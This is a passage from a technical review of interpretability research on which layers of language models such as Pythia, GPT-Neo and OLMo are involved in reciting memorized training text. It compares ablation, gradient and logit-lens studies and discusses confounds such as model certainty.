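The experiment disables all the heads in a layer together, so it could also have missed a selective role for attention in the lower layers. In Pythia-1B, for example, short-circuiting the whole first layer would probably make the model collapse, which would hide the role of the single head that Eichin and colleagues found especially important for recitation. However, they found no such head in larger Pythia models, and Menta and colleagues tested only models larger than Pythia-1B.

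The result for upper attention is therefore compatible with an important role for the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues try to reconcile the two by distinguishing text a model guesses from text it recalls.

### Suppressing recitation through upper MLPs

Editing upper layers can also suppress recitation well without changing attention. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited the MLPs of OLMo-2 7B, an open 32-layer model. The best edits were in layers 23 to 25, counting from 0, which is 75 to 81% of the way up. These depths fall within the range that Menta and colleagues identified in GPT-Neo 1.3B.

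The method uses the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. A direction that many texts rely on has high curvature when averaged over a large sample. A direction that only one memorized text relies on has low average curvature, because it makes no difference to the others. Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix W into components:

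W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with the curvature of each component approximately λᵢμⱼ

The vectors vⱼ are the main directions in which the matrix's inputs vary, and the vectors uᵢ are the main directions of the gradients at its output. The numbers μⱼ and λᵢ measure the strength of each direction. Merullo and colleagues kept just enough of the highest-curvature components to account for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

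The layers were chosen by testing early, middle and late layers, alone and in groups of up to three, for the best balance between suppressing recitation and preserving other abilities. This search required a set of memorized texts, although the edit itself does not. The weights also showed some sign of a difference at about this depth. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, memorized text activated the lower half of the directions, ranked by curvature, 23% more strongly than other text did.

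The edit nearly eliminated recitation of 48-token continuations from the training data, but it also reduced some other abilities:

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized training text, recited in full | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Historical quotations, last 8 tokens correct | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 80.4% | 80.0% |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 77.2% | 75.5% |
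| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% |

In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit would have seemed almost harmless if the model had been tested only on science questions and pronouns. Menta and colleagues used similar benchmarks and did not test arithmetic, so they could have missed a comparable loss in any of their models that could do arithmetic before the edit.

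These results support the view that the upper layers matter, but they weaken the case for attention, since Merullo and colleagues left attention unchanged. They consider memorization hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed. In an image model with 12 layers, editing the first and last layers together was most effective. They do not claim to have erased the memorized text from OLMo. When they shifted the prompts to start or end at slightly different points, the edited model recited about 13 tokens on average, compared with fewer than 7 from the original prompts.

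## The view that the layers depend on the text and on the model

The studies that favor the lower layers and the study that favors upper attention used different texts and methods, so each could be right about the texts it examined. Dentan and colleagues proposed this explanation in August 2025. They separated memorized texts that a model can largely work out from the prompt ("guess") from all other memorized texts ("recall"). In Pythia 12B, the attention patterns typical of guess texts were in the lower layers, and those typical of recall texts were in the top layers.

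### Recite, reconstruct, recollect

In 2024, Prashanth and colleagues sorted memorized texts into three categories: recited, recollected and reconstructed. Recited and recollected sequences differ in how many copies appear in the training data. Reconstructed sequences follow a simple template, which a model can continue without having stored the text. They used rules to detect two such templates, repetition ("Go Go Go") and counting ("23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3").

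Recited sequences were the majority in every Pythia model examined. The share of recollected sequences grew from 4.5% in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, to 11.3% in the 12B model, while the share of reconstructed ones barely changed. If the layers involved depend on the type of text, an average over everything a model has memorized could shift with model size just because the mixture changes.

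Prashanth and colleagues designed these categories to help predict which texts a model will memorize. They did not look inside the model, so the categories may not match different ways of reciting. The categories can also overlap. For example, in the version that Dentan and colleagues tested, a number sequence that occurs ten times counts as recited, although it also follows a template.

### Attention patterns as images

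Dentan and colleagues tested whether such categories correspond to differences in attention. For a sample of 64 tokens, each attention head produces a 64-by-64 table of how much each position attends to itself and to every earlier one. They combined the tables of all the heads in a layer, taking either the largest or the average value in each cell. For Pythia 12B, this turns each sample into a stack of 36 images, one per layer.

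They then trained convolutional neural networks, a design common in image recognition, to identify a sample's category from its stack. These networks can recognize a pattern wherever it appears in an attention table. This is useful because a repeated phrase, for instance, produces a diagonal stripe whose position depends on where the phrase occurs in the text. If the networks keep confusing two categories, the model probably attends to both kinds of text in similar ways.

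The F1 score for a category combines the share of its samples that the networks classify correctly with the share of samples assigned to it that belong there. Dentan and colleagues ranked each set of categories by its lowest F1 score, so one poorly matched category was enough to lower a set's rank. They compared 54 sets on Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B, with 4,000 training samples and 2,000 test samples per category.

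In the winning set, the guess category contains every memorized sample that fits one of the older templates, plus those whose continuation overlaps heavily with the prompt. They measured overlap with two ROUGE scores, one for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts and one for shared runs of three words. A sample qualifies if either score is above 0.5, which they describe as meaning that the prompt constrains about half of the continuation. All other memorized samples are classed as recall.

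| Categories, in addition to non-memorized text | Lowest F1 score |
|---|---|
| Guess; all other memorized text | 89.0 |
| Reconstruct; all other memorized text | 87.7 |
| Recite; all other memorized text | 80.8 |
| Code; all other memorized text | 75.6 |
| Recite; reconstruct; recollect | 64.7 |

The gap between 89.0 and 64.7 is somewhat misleading, because choosing among four categories is harder than choosing among three. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 100, the scores are about 84 and 53. Most of the improvement comes from no longer separating texts by their number of copies. Keeping the older reconstruct category and merging everything else gives 87.7, so the new overlap rule adds only 1.3 points.

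Dentan and colleagues conclude that duplication helps a model to memorize a text but does not change how it recites it. This is compatible with the training study by Eichin and colleagues, in which other data worked against recited sequences but not recollected ones. Two texts may need different amounts of repetition during training, yet the trained model may produce them in the same way. But the score of 80.8 for recited text is well above chance, so attention carries some information about the number of copies. This may be only because rare memorized texts are more often templates.

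A bigger problem is that the overlap rule assigns the label "guess" from the text alone, without testing whether a model could guess the continuation. After a newsletter's sign-up notice, "You can unsubscribe at any time" is fairly predictable for a model that has read many such notices, but it may share few words with the prompt and so count as recall. Repetition also produces diagonal stripes in ordinary text, so the networks may have learned to detect repetitive text rather than a distinct way of reciting. Adding equally repetitive texts that the model has not memorized would help distinguish these possibilities.

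### The layers typical of guess and recall

To find the layers that distinguish the categories, Dentan and colleagues worked backwards through the trained image networks. Let Bₗ(c) be a table showing where more attention in layer l would raise the network's score for category c. For a sample from category c, with N categories in total, they computed:

Cₗ = Bₗ(c) − (1 / (N − 1)) · Σ Bₗ(c′), summed over the other categories c′

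The subtraction removes features that all categories share, such as each token's attention to itself. The researchers then set negative values to zero, rescaled the rest, multiplied the results by the actual attention values, and averaged over the samples.

In Pythia 12B, guess texts stood out most at layer 6 of 36. The attention there formed diagonal stripes that linked tokens to similar passages in the prompt, and layers 7 to 9 showed much the same pattern. Recall texts stood out most at the last layer, where they were distinguished by each token's attention to the few tokens just before it. Layers 31 to 35 showed the same pattern. Non-memorized text stood out most in the middle layers.

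These depths match the earlier studies well. Layer 6 of 36 is 17% of the way up, the same relative depth as the attention head that Stoehr and colleagues singled out in GPT-Neo 125M. Layers 31 to 36 fall within the top quarter that Menta and colleagues identified in GPT-Neo 1.3B. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the lower layers can handle repetition and syntax because these need little processing. They also argue that Menta and colleagues could disable upper attention without much harm because ordinary text relies more on the middle layers.

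However, a layer stands out in this analysis if its attention helps an image network tell the categories apart, whether or not Pythia needs that layer to recite. If attention in layer 3 were essential for guess, recall and non-memorized text alike, the subtraction would remove most of its contribution and the layer would look unimportant. Recall texts could therefore depend heavily on the lower layers without this method revealing it. The analysis also leaves out the MLPs, where Eichin and colleagues found the most self-alignment.

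Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and propose disabling attention separately for each type of text. If they are right, short-circuiting the top layers should stop a model from reciting recall texts but not from reciting most guess texts.

### Does code explain the GPT-Neo result?

Dentan and colleagues also suggest why Stoehr and colleagues found the lower layers so prominent. They found that 54% of the samples in the GPT-Neo dataset were code. They argue that because code has a strict syntax, the prompt often constrains what follows, and the lower layers can pick up the regularities.

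Existing results already give reasons to doubt this. Stoehr and colleagues had removed paragraphs in which fewer than half of the tokens were distinct, which excluded the most repetitive code. They also compared memorized and non-memorized paragraphs from the same collection, so code can explain the difference only if it is more common among the memorized ones. An overall share of 54% does not establish that. Code is also not a good substitute for the guess category. When Dentan and colleagues replaced guess with code, the lowest F1 score fell from 89.0 to 75.6.

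The later study of Pythia's training is a better test because Eichin and colleagues filtered out code and repeating patterns. They still found the lower layers the most involved, so a result that favors the lower layers does not require code or repetitive text.

This does not refute the distinction between guess and recall. Eichin and colleagues measured which weights would change, and how much the loss would respond, if the model trained on a text again. Dentan and colleagues measured where a trained model attends while processing the text. Both could be right about the same passage, because training could store it mainly in the lower MLPs even if the most distinctive attention during recitation is near the output.

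The two studies also concentrated on different models. Eichin and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-1B and left out the 12B model because of the compute it required, while the published layer profile for guess and recall comes from the 12B model. Eichin and colleagues did find that in models with at least 1.4 billion weights, memorized sequences aligned most with one another in higher attention layers than in smaller models, which brings the two accounts somewhat closer together.

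Their filter also differs from the guess rule. A prose passage that reuses much of its prompt's vocabulary without repeating long strings might pass the filter. Useful further checks would be to apply the overlap rule to the 64 memorized sequences in the training study and to repeat the original gradient measurement in GPT-Neo on prose alone.

### Guessing and recalling within one passage

A single passage may contain both guessed and recalled tokens. Huang and colleagues found evidence of this in July 2024, in their experiments with pairs of Pythia models, one trained on a set of new passages and the other not. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from news sites, Wikipedia, code repositories and other sources. All were published after Pythia's training cutoff, so any recitation of them had to come from the added training.

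When Huang and colleagues replaced the vectors of single prompt tokens in Pythia 160M, at every position and every layer, many of the recited tokens stayed the same. Fewer tokens depended on the prompt later in the recitation. The tokens that did not depend on it often depended on nearby words in ways that resembled grammar. For example, the object of a verb depended on the verb, and a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one. Huang and colleagues found similar patterns in Pythia 6.9B, using 50 passages it had memorized in its original training. They suggest that a model memorizes information about some of the tokens and fills in the others with its general knowledge of language.

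A token that doesn't depend on the prompt can still come from memory. Once the model has recited "You can unsubscribe at", it may need only those words to retrieve the rest of the notice. Replacing one vector at a time can also miss information that several prompt tokens share.

The comparison with the untrained copy avoids both problems. That copy had never seen the passages, but it correctly predicted about 25% of the roughly 2,000 memorized tokens that Huang and colleagues analyzed, so those tokens required no memory of the passage. The added training made a difference for the rest, though the model may have used many of its ordinary language skills to produce them.

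General language ability also affects how much a model memorizes. Huang and colleagues trained models on passages and on versions of the same passages with their tokens shuffled. In all but one of the checkpoints they compared at their main insertion rate, the models memorized longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones. If a model needed only an unusual combination of tokens to look up a stored text, the shuffled passages should have been at least as easy to memorize.

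The same work casts doubt on recollection as a separate category. After training on a passage once, in a batch of 128 sequences, Pythia 6.9B could reproduce only about 12 tokens of it, and about 5 tokens of a shuffled passage. The original training used batches of 1,024, which should make learning from a single occurrence even harder. Dentan and colleagues cite these experiments to support their view that memorization after a few exposures may be an illusion, because the text has near-copies or follows a template.

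The terms "guess" and "recall" may therefore describe individual tokens better than whole passages. A layer profile for a 32-token continuation averages over tokens that the model could have predicted without memorizing them and tokens that it had to memorize, so two passages could have different profiles mainly because they contain different proportions of the two kinds of token.

Dentan and colleagues interpret the top layers in a similar way. They propose that the prompt triggers some of the tokens in a recall text, and short-range attention near the output fills the gaps between them. If so, even the layers most typical of recall would mostly be completing text, not retrieving it. They add that this ability differs from the one used for ordinary text, since non-memorized samples stand out in other layers. Huang and colleagues found much more overlap between recitation and ordinary language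 processing, but they compared the two copies in a model with only 160 million weights.

### Important heads in 20 models

The evidence for guess and recall comes entirely from Pythia, as do the depth results of Eichin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (March 2026), Bowen Chen, Namgi Han and Yusuke Miyao looked at 20 models from six families with known training data: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder (trained only on code) and three generations of OLMo.

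To measure the importance of an attention head, they replaced its output with the average of the other heads in the same layer and had the model generate a memorized continuation again. The printed formula for a continuation of N tokens is:

importance = (1/N) Σₖ I(pₖ = tₖ)

Here pₖ and tₖ are the tokens at position k with and without the replacement, and I is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, this gives the highest score to a head whose removal changes nothing. The text around the formula states the opposite, that a larger score means a more important head. The appendix also interprets an average score of 0.15 in the first layer of OLMo1 1B as a change in 15% of the tokens. The intended formula is almost certainly:

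importance = (1/N) Σₖ I(pₖ ≠ tₖ)

The numbers support this correction. If the printed version were right, replacing one head in that layer would change 85% of the output on average, and 95% in the larger OLMo1 7B.

Chen, Han and Miyao then took the top 20% of heads and checked how many were the same for different texts. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets would overlap by about 11%.

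| Model | Overlap between texts from one domain | Overlap between domains | Heads in the top 20% for every domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58% | 46% | 1.6% |
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| OLMo2 1B | 58% | 52% | 4.7% |
| OLMo2 13B | 88% | 19% | 0.4% |
| OLMo3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.4% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |

In the larger models, a head that matters for reciting one kind of text often has no special importance for another. In Pythia 12B, the overlap in important heads between two domains is barely above chance. This fairly directly supports the view that the components involved depend on the text, and the evidence comes from ablation, which the guess and recall study did not use. The 1B models reuse many more heads across domains, which fits the finding that switching off a single head could stop most recitation in Pythia-1B but not in larger Pythia models.

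Tied scores may exaggerate the overlap within a domain. In a large model, replacing one head often leaves a continuation unchanged, so many heads could score zero. If a sorting program breaks these ties in a fixed order, it will fill the remaining places in the top 20% with the same heads for every text.

The depth of the important heads differed between model families. Chen, Han and Miyao compared Pythia 12B with OLMo2 13B, which has a similar number of layers. In both models, most of the heads that mattered across domains were in the early to middle layers. Above those layers, the number of such heads declined steadily in Pythia, while OLMo2 had another group in the middle to later layers.

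They also averaged the importance of all the heads in each layer and compared these layer profiles across models. The profiles of Pythia models of different sizes had an average similarity close to 0.9, and those of the three OLMo generations were also similar. StarCoder's profile differed most from the others. They conclude that no layer profile is universal and that each family's profile depends on its training recipe. The only feature they found across families was that the first layers generally scored high.

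That common feature may have little to do with memorization. The head ablations used only memorized sequences, so they can't show whether the same heads matter as much for ordinary text. Menta and colleagues found that disabling attention in the first layers damages nearly everything a model does, and replacing a single early head could have a milder form of this effect. The scores, like token accuracy, also penalize a correct recitation that is shifted by a word.

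The differences between families are also hard to separate from differences between texts. Each model recited passages from its own training data, and the families memorize different material. In the study's classification, structured text such as code made up 74% of what Pythia 12B had memorized but only 44% for OLMo2 13B. The classification is rough, since it counts emails and parliamentary proceedings in Pythia's data as structured. Still, some of the apparent differences between families could come from their training data. Testing several families on the same memorized phrases would separate the two effects, and idioms would suit such a test well.

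### Wrong labels and the difficulty of the task

Dankers and Titov (2024) did hold the data constant across models, though they studied a different kind of memorization. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, they trained four 12-layer models, including GPT-Neo 125M and Pythia 160M, on 12 classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They gave 15% of the training examples a wrong label, much as Maini and colleagues had done with images. To locate the memorization, they replaced layers with the corresponding layers from a model trained on the correct labels and checked whether the wrong answers disappeared.

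Replacing a single layer usually reversed less than 15% of the memorized labels. In two tasks examined in detail, a full reversal required replacing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Early layers mattered more overall, but the most important layers varied with the task. They were earliest for tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and later for topic classification and some hate speech detection. The better a model handled new examples of a task, the more its later layers contributed to memorizing the wrong labels.

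When Dankers and Titov retrained layers on correctly labeled examples, the four models largely agreed on which tasks involved deeper layers. Their rankings of the tasks had an average correlation of 0.85. The model may therefore matter less than the comparison of families suggests when the data are the same. But these models are all small, and a wrong label is a single forced choice, so the result may not carry over to a recited paragraph.

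Dankers and Titov also tested their methods on models whose memorization they had confined to two known layers. Replacing or retraining layers identified the right ones almost every time. The layer with the largest gradients was one of the right two in just over 60% of cases, compared with 17% by chance. In Pythia, the gradients were barely better than chance.

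## How recall differs from ordinary next-token prediction across the layers

A model uses the same layers to recite a license notice and to continue an email it has never seen. A layer profile of recitation is therefore hard to interpret without a profile of unmemorized text for comparison. Some patterns found in studies of recall also appear in ordinary text. For example, the word the model finally predicts often ranks first before the last layer.

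### How an ordinary prediction takes shape

The blog post that introduced the logit lens in 2020 briefly suggested that a model makes an early guess and refines it from layer to layer. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out how the MLPs could do this. They treated the running vector h as a provisional set of probabilities for the next word, and each MLP as an update to it. An MLP adds a weighted sum of vectors, Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ, so the probability of a word w after the update is:

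p(w) ∝ exp(e·h) · Πⱼ exp(mⱼ e·vⱼ)

Here e is the part of the output matrix for w. Each vector vⱼ multiplies the word's probability by its own factor, before softmax rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In a 24-layer GPT-2, words mostly became the top prediction because the MLPs raised their scores. Even words that had just been replaced as the top prediction received a slightly positive score, on average, from the ten most influential vectors in the layer, so they were replaced mainly because other words' scores rose more.

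Geva and colleagues also counted how often an MLP below the last layer made GPT-2's eventual prediction the top candidate, where it stayed through the remaining layers. This happened in 1,579 of 2,000 Wikipedia examples that GPT-2 had not seen in training. Predictions that take the lead before the last layer are therefore common in ordinary text and aren't in themselves a sign of recall.

The layer at which a model settles on a word depends on the kind of word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and read out each layer with the tuned lens, the corrected version of the logit lens. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the leading candidates were among the ten most frequent tokens, which make up only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, other tokens had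 replaced almost 80% of these early candidates. Gupta and colleagues regard the early candidates as statistical guesses, since common words are the best prediction when a model has gathered little context.

They then recorded the first layer at which the model's final choice reached the top of the ranking, and did the same for correct answers to factual questions. These are the approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers:

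| Token the model predicts | Layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 | 16% |
| Noun, verb or adjective | 20 | 63% |
| Answer of one token | 15 | 47% |
| Answer of three tokens: first token | 27 | 84% |
| Answer of three tokens: second token | 20 | 63% |
| Answer of three tokens: third token | 12 | 38% |

A determiner may reach the top early just because it is the default guess. But the order stayed much the same when Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer after which a word stayed at the top. The three-token answers also show how context speeds up a prediction. The model has to predict "New" from "The Statue of Liberty is located in", but once it has written "New York", the next token, "City", is nearly determined.

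The upper half of the network mainly adjusts next-token probabilities. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, mostly on ten grade-school math problems. The size of each layer's output relative to the residual stream dropped sharply near the middle of the network, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

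Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the upper half changed the current prediction about as much as skipping a lower one, but had little effect on the computations in later layers. When they skipped an upper layer only at earlier positions, the predictions at later positions hardly changed, unless the layer was one of a few at the very top. From about the middle layer onward, the logit lens predictions also matched the final output more and more closely. They conclude that the upper half refines the prediction for the current token and produces little that later tokens use. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar underuse of depth in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained for reasoning.

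Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. This gives some support to comparing models by relative depth, but it only shows that the vectors are similar, and the layers could still do different things with them.

### Memorized and unmemorized text side by side

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao applied the logit lens to memorized and unmemorized sequences in all six of their model families. In both, the probability of the token rose gradually through the early layers and then jumped in the later ones. They conclude that the late jump is mainly a general part of producing output.

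In the later layers, the probability of memorized tokens was often more than 0.5 higher than that of unmemorized ones, and memorized tokens became highly predictable well before the last layer. Chen, Han and Miyao suggest that early layers prepare the memorized content and later layers convert it into probabilities. The read-outs are consistent with this idea but don't test it.

The size of the gap also depends on an unusually strict definition of unmemorized text, which requires that none of the 32 tokens the model generates match the original at the same position. Ordinary sequences rarely meet this definition. In Pythia-1B, Eichin and colleagues found that the true token ranked first at more than 40% of the positions in their control sequences when the model read the correct text up to that point. At that rate, the first generated token alone would exclude about two fifths of ordinary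 sequences. The unmemorized group therefore contains text that is especially hard to continue, which makes memorized text look more distinctive than it would beside a typical passage.

### Recovery from noise

Chen, Han and Miyao also tested how well the models recover from a disturbance. They added random noise to the residual stream after the first layer:

h̃ = h + ε, where the standard deviation of ε is α · RMS(h)

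RMS(h) is the root mean square, or typical size, of the numbers in the stream, and α ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. For a vector of typical length, the cosine similarity between the noisy and original versions is about 1/√(1 + α²), which is about 0.89 at the strongest noise. They then measured how similar each attention head's output was with and without the noise.

The similarity fell in the early layers and generally recovered in later ones, as if the model had filtered out some of the noise, but it recovered less for memorized sequences. The MLP outputs followed a similar pattern, though in the early layers they stayed closer to the originals for memorized text than for unmemorized text. Chen, Han and Miyao interpret the weaker recovery as evidence that recitation relies on sensitive pathways, and therefore on specific components.

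The noise also affected some kinds of text more than others. Structured text, such as code, made up 74% of the sequences that Pythia 12B could recite without noise and 91% of those it could still recite at the strongest setting. In OLMo3 32B, this share stayed between 44% and 45%. Recitation of prose therefore seems more fragile in Pythia. The larger and newer OLMo models tolerated noise better overall.

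This result seems to conflict with Stoehr and colleagues' earlier finding that replacing a single prompt token changed memorized continuations less than others. But they changed only one of 50 positions, whereas the noise affected all of them. They also measured which tokens the model produced, while the noise test compared internal vectors. If the correct token scores far above the others, the vector can shift considerably without changing which token the model produces. The memorization scores can't resolve the conflict, because an unmemorized sequence starts with a score of zero and has no correct tokens to lose.

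Another possible explanation for the weaker recovery is the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. When confidence is high, the upper layers may move the running vector a long way in one direction. If noise stops the model from recognizing the text, that movement disappears, so the vectors with and without noise are very different. When confidence is low, the model spreads its probability over many common words with or without noise, so the two vectors may be similar. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the same noise to ordinary text that the model predicts as confidently as memorized text.

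### What each study used as ordinary text

The studies of recall don't share a definition of ordinary text, and each comparison group leaves different explanations open.

| Study | Comparison text | What it controls for | Main differences that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haviv and colleagues | random Wikipedia excerpts | length | kind of word predicted, certainty |
| Haviv and colleagues | idioms the model failed to complete | kind of phrase | certainty; some may be memorized |
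| Stoehr and colleagues | paragraphs with an exact match of 0 to 10 | source and length | certainty, duplication, kind of text |
| Eichin and colleagues | non-extractable sequences | broad range of duplication, exclusion of code | certainty, exact number of copies |
| Chen, Han and Miyao | sequences with no correct token | length | certainty, difficulty of the text |

The kind of word being predicted affects the comparison between idioms and Wikipedia excerpts. Idioms nearly always end in a content word such as "milk" or "lunch", while the next word in a random excerpt is often "the", "of" or a comma. In Pythia 6.9B, predictions of function words settle about 15 layers earlier than predictions of content words, so the excerpts should have a different layer profile from the idioms even if the model recalls nothing.

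Haviv and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a word's frequency and its starting rank, but they used the logit lens. Gupta and colleagues found that the logit lens ranks rare tokens highest in the early layers, while the tuned lens ranks very common ones highest. To check that the tuned lens wasn't simply biased toward common words, they trained it with "the" counted a thousand times less often, and "the" was still the second most frequent candidate in the early layers. A weak correlation under the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that frequency doesn't matter.

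Idioms that the model completes incorrectly make a better comparison, because they are the same kind of phrase and call for the same kind of word. However, these errors are partly due to low confidence, so the model's confidence also differs between the recalled and failed idioms. Haviv and colleagues could reduce this problem by selecting the failed idioms for which the model predicted a wrong word with high confidence.

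Eichin and colleagues controlled for duplication, a major cause of memorization. One weakness is that their controls came from the end of the training data, so at most checkpoints the model had not yet seen them, though it may already have seen the memorized sequences several times. This probably matters less for the controls with more than five copies, some of which the model would have seen earlier. Both control groups had nearly the same self-alignment, so earlier exposure alone is unlikely to explain why memorized text had more.

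### Certainty or memory?

None of these comparisons matched memorized and ordinary text for how certain the model was of the next token. This is the most serious problem, because certainty alone can produce several of the reported differences.

Take the steep late rise in probability. At any layer, the log-odds of a token depend on its score z and the scores zⱼ of all the other tokens:

log[p / (1 − p)] = z − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

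Suppose again that all the other tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are tied, and that one token's lead grows by the same amount at every layer. If the lead reaches 11.3 points at the output, the token's probability rises from about 4% two thirds of the way through the network to 62% at the end. If the lead reaches only 9.4 points, the probability rises from about 1% to 19% over the same layers. The more probable token appears to surge in the last third of the network, although both leads grew steadily.

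A plot of log-odds instead of probabilities should show both cases as straight lines. If memorized tokens still showed a bend partway through the layers, this would suggest the model actually starts working differently at that depth.

The best control would be ordinary tokens that grammar or context lets the model predict as confidently as memorized ones, such as a closing bracket or a surname that the passage has just repeated several times. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 both to such a token and to a word from a memorized notice, any difference between their layer profiles can't be due to the model's final confidence. Copying a name from the prompt has its own mechanism, so the control group should include several kinds of predictable token.

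It would also help to compare uncertain memorized tokens with equally uncertain ordinary ones. Memorized text does contain uncertain tokens, since the newsletter notice that GPT-Neo recites has a typical probability of only about 34% per token. Researchers would have to match individual tokens, because memorization and low loss are hard to separate across whole paragraphs. Stoehr and colleagues found that splitting their collection by loss gave nearly the same groups as splitting it by exact match. The low-loss group contained even more code, which they suggest is because code offers fewer alternative wordings.

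Two studies measured how much information remains after accounting for the model's certainty. Haviv and colleagues found that a classifier using the full probability profile identified memorized idioms in GPT-2 large hardly better than one using only the final probability, and the difference was smaller than the variation between test splits.

The second check comes from the study of Pythia's training, where gradient measures helped identify memorized sequences even when the classifier already had the loss as an input. The improvement was larger in a bigger model, Pythia 6.9B, where accuracy at step 10,000 rose from 77.3% with loss alone to 88.3% with the other measures added. Eichin and colleagues explain that larger models predict all text better, so loss distinguishes the groups less well. Most of the additional information came from how sensitive a text was to changes in the weights and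 whether other updates worked against it.

This is good evidence that memorization involves more than certainty. But the classifier used totals for the whole model, so its results don't show that the layer profile contains any of the additional information. The larger models may still be the best ones to test, since they should confidently predict more unmemorized text.

Certainty can also cause memorization, which makes the two harder to separate. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned existing models on a million new sequences at a time and tested which sequences the models could then recite, excluding any they could already recite. For Pythia 1.4B, measures of how well the model predicted a text before fine-tuning alone distinguished the sequences it later memorized from the others with a score of 0.87 to 0.995,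 depending on the kind of text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Some of the sequences that Borkar and colleagues studied started with a low loss. Others started with a high loss that fell either after a single training step or slowly. Matching groups by certainty may therefore remove part of what makes some texts easy to memorize.

However, the same experiment suggests a way around this. Researchers could compare layer readouts for the same sequences before and after the additional training, focusing on sequences the model predicted well from the start. The text would be identical and the model's certainty similar, but the model could recite the text only after the training. Borkar and colleagues didn't examine layers. Huang and colleagues came closer to this comparison. They compared two copies of a Pythia model and found that the one that had never seen the passages predicted about a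 quarter of the memorized tokens. Those tokens could serve as controls within the same passage.

### The differences that remain

The best-supported difference is that the gradient shifts toward the lower layers. The model's certainty can affect this result only by giving some tokens in a paragraph more weight than others. The study of Pythia's training also points to the lower layers, and it used different models and a different measure.

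Still, the direct comparison of gradients comes from one small model. Another possible confound is word type, since the few uncertain tokens in a recitation may be mostly content words, while an ordinary paragraph's gradient comes from words of every kind. If different kinds of word depend on different layers, the gradient profiles would differ for reasons unrelated to memory. Comparing log-odds gradients for the same kinds of word would show how much of the shift remains.

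There is weaker evidence that candidate promotion and confidence boosting are more sharply divided in recall than in ordinary prediction. Ordinary text also shows an early lead and a late rise, and certainty makes the late rise look steeper. Memorized words don't clearly settle at an unusual depth either. The endings of memorized idioms first rank top about 56% of the way through the layers in GPT-2 large, compared with about 63% for ordinary content words in Pythia 6.9B. This comparison is rough because the models and lenses differ, but it gives no reason to think that memorized words settle much earlier than ordinary ones.

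The evidence is weakest for the claim that recall relies less than ordinary prediction on attention in the middle layers. Dentan and colleagues found that attention in those layers was most typical of non-memorized text in Pythia 12B, but they didn't test whether the model needed it to predict either kind of text. Research on how models use their layers in ordinary prediction makes the claim plausible. When Csordás and colleagues erased the information at individual prompt tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, the answer to a math problem was affected only if they erased it before about the middle of the network. In ordinary prediction, the model may therefore gather most of its context by that point. But they didn't examine memorized text, for which the model might gather context at the same depth. Disabling attention in the middle layers while the model predicts memorized tokens, and ordinary tokens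 it predicts with equal confidence, would test the difference directly.

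## Whether gradients, read-outs and ablations locate the same thing

The main studies of recall use different methods as well as different models. Their results could differ even if all the models recalled text in the same way, because different methods can give different layer profiles for the same mechanism.

### One mechanism with several layer profiles

Suppose a three-layer model can continue "crying over spilt" only with "milk" or "wine". If we call the score of "milk" minus the score of "wine" the lead, the probability of "milk" is 1/(1 + e^(−lead)).

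Layer 1 responds to the phrase by writing a signature of size w₁ = 1 into the residual stream, in a direction that the output matrix can't read. Layer 2 turns the signature into a lead for "milk" of w₂ = 1 times its size. Layer 3 adds w₃ = 2 times that lead. The final lead is:

D = w₁w₂ + w₃w₁w₂ = w₁w₂(1 + w₃) = 3

The gradients of the final lead follow from this formula:

∂D/∂w₁ = w₂(1 + w₃) = 3

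∂D/∂w₂ = w₁(1 + w₃) = 3

∂D/∂w₃ = w₁w₂ = 1

| Measurement | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after this layer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of "milk" under the logit lens | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Gradient of the final lead | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Final probability of "milk" without this layer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The gradients point to layers 1 and 2. The logit lens shows nothing at layer 1, puts "milk" ahead at layer 2, and shows a confident prediction only at layer 3, which supplies two thirds of the final lead. Removing layer 1 or layer 2 destroys recall, but removing layer 3 leaves "milk" ahead with a lower probability.

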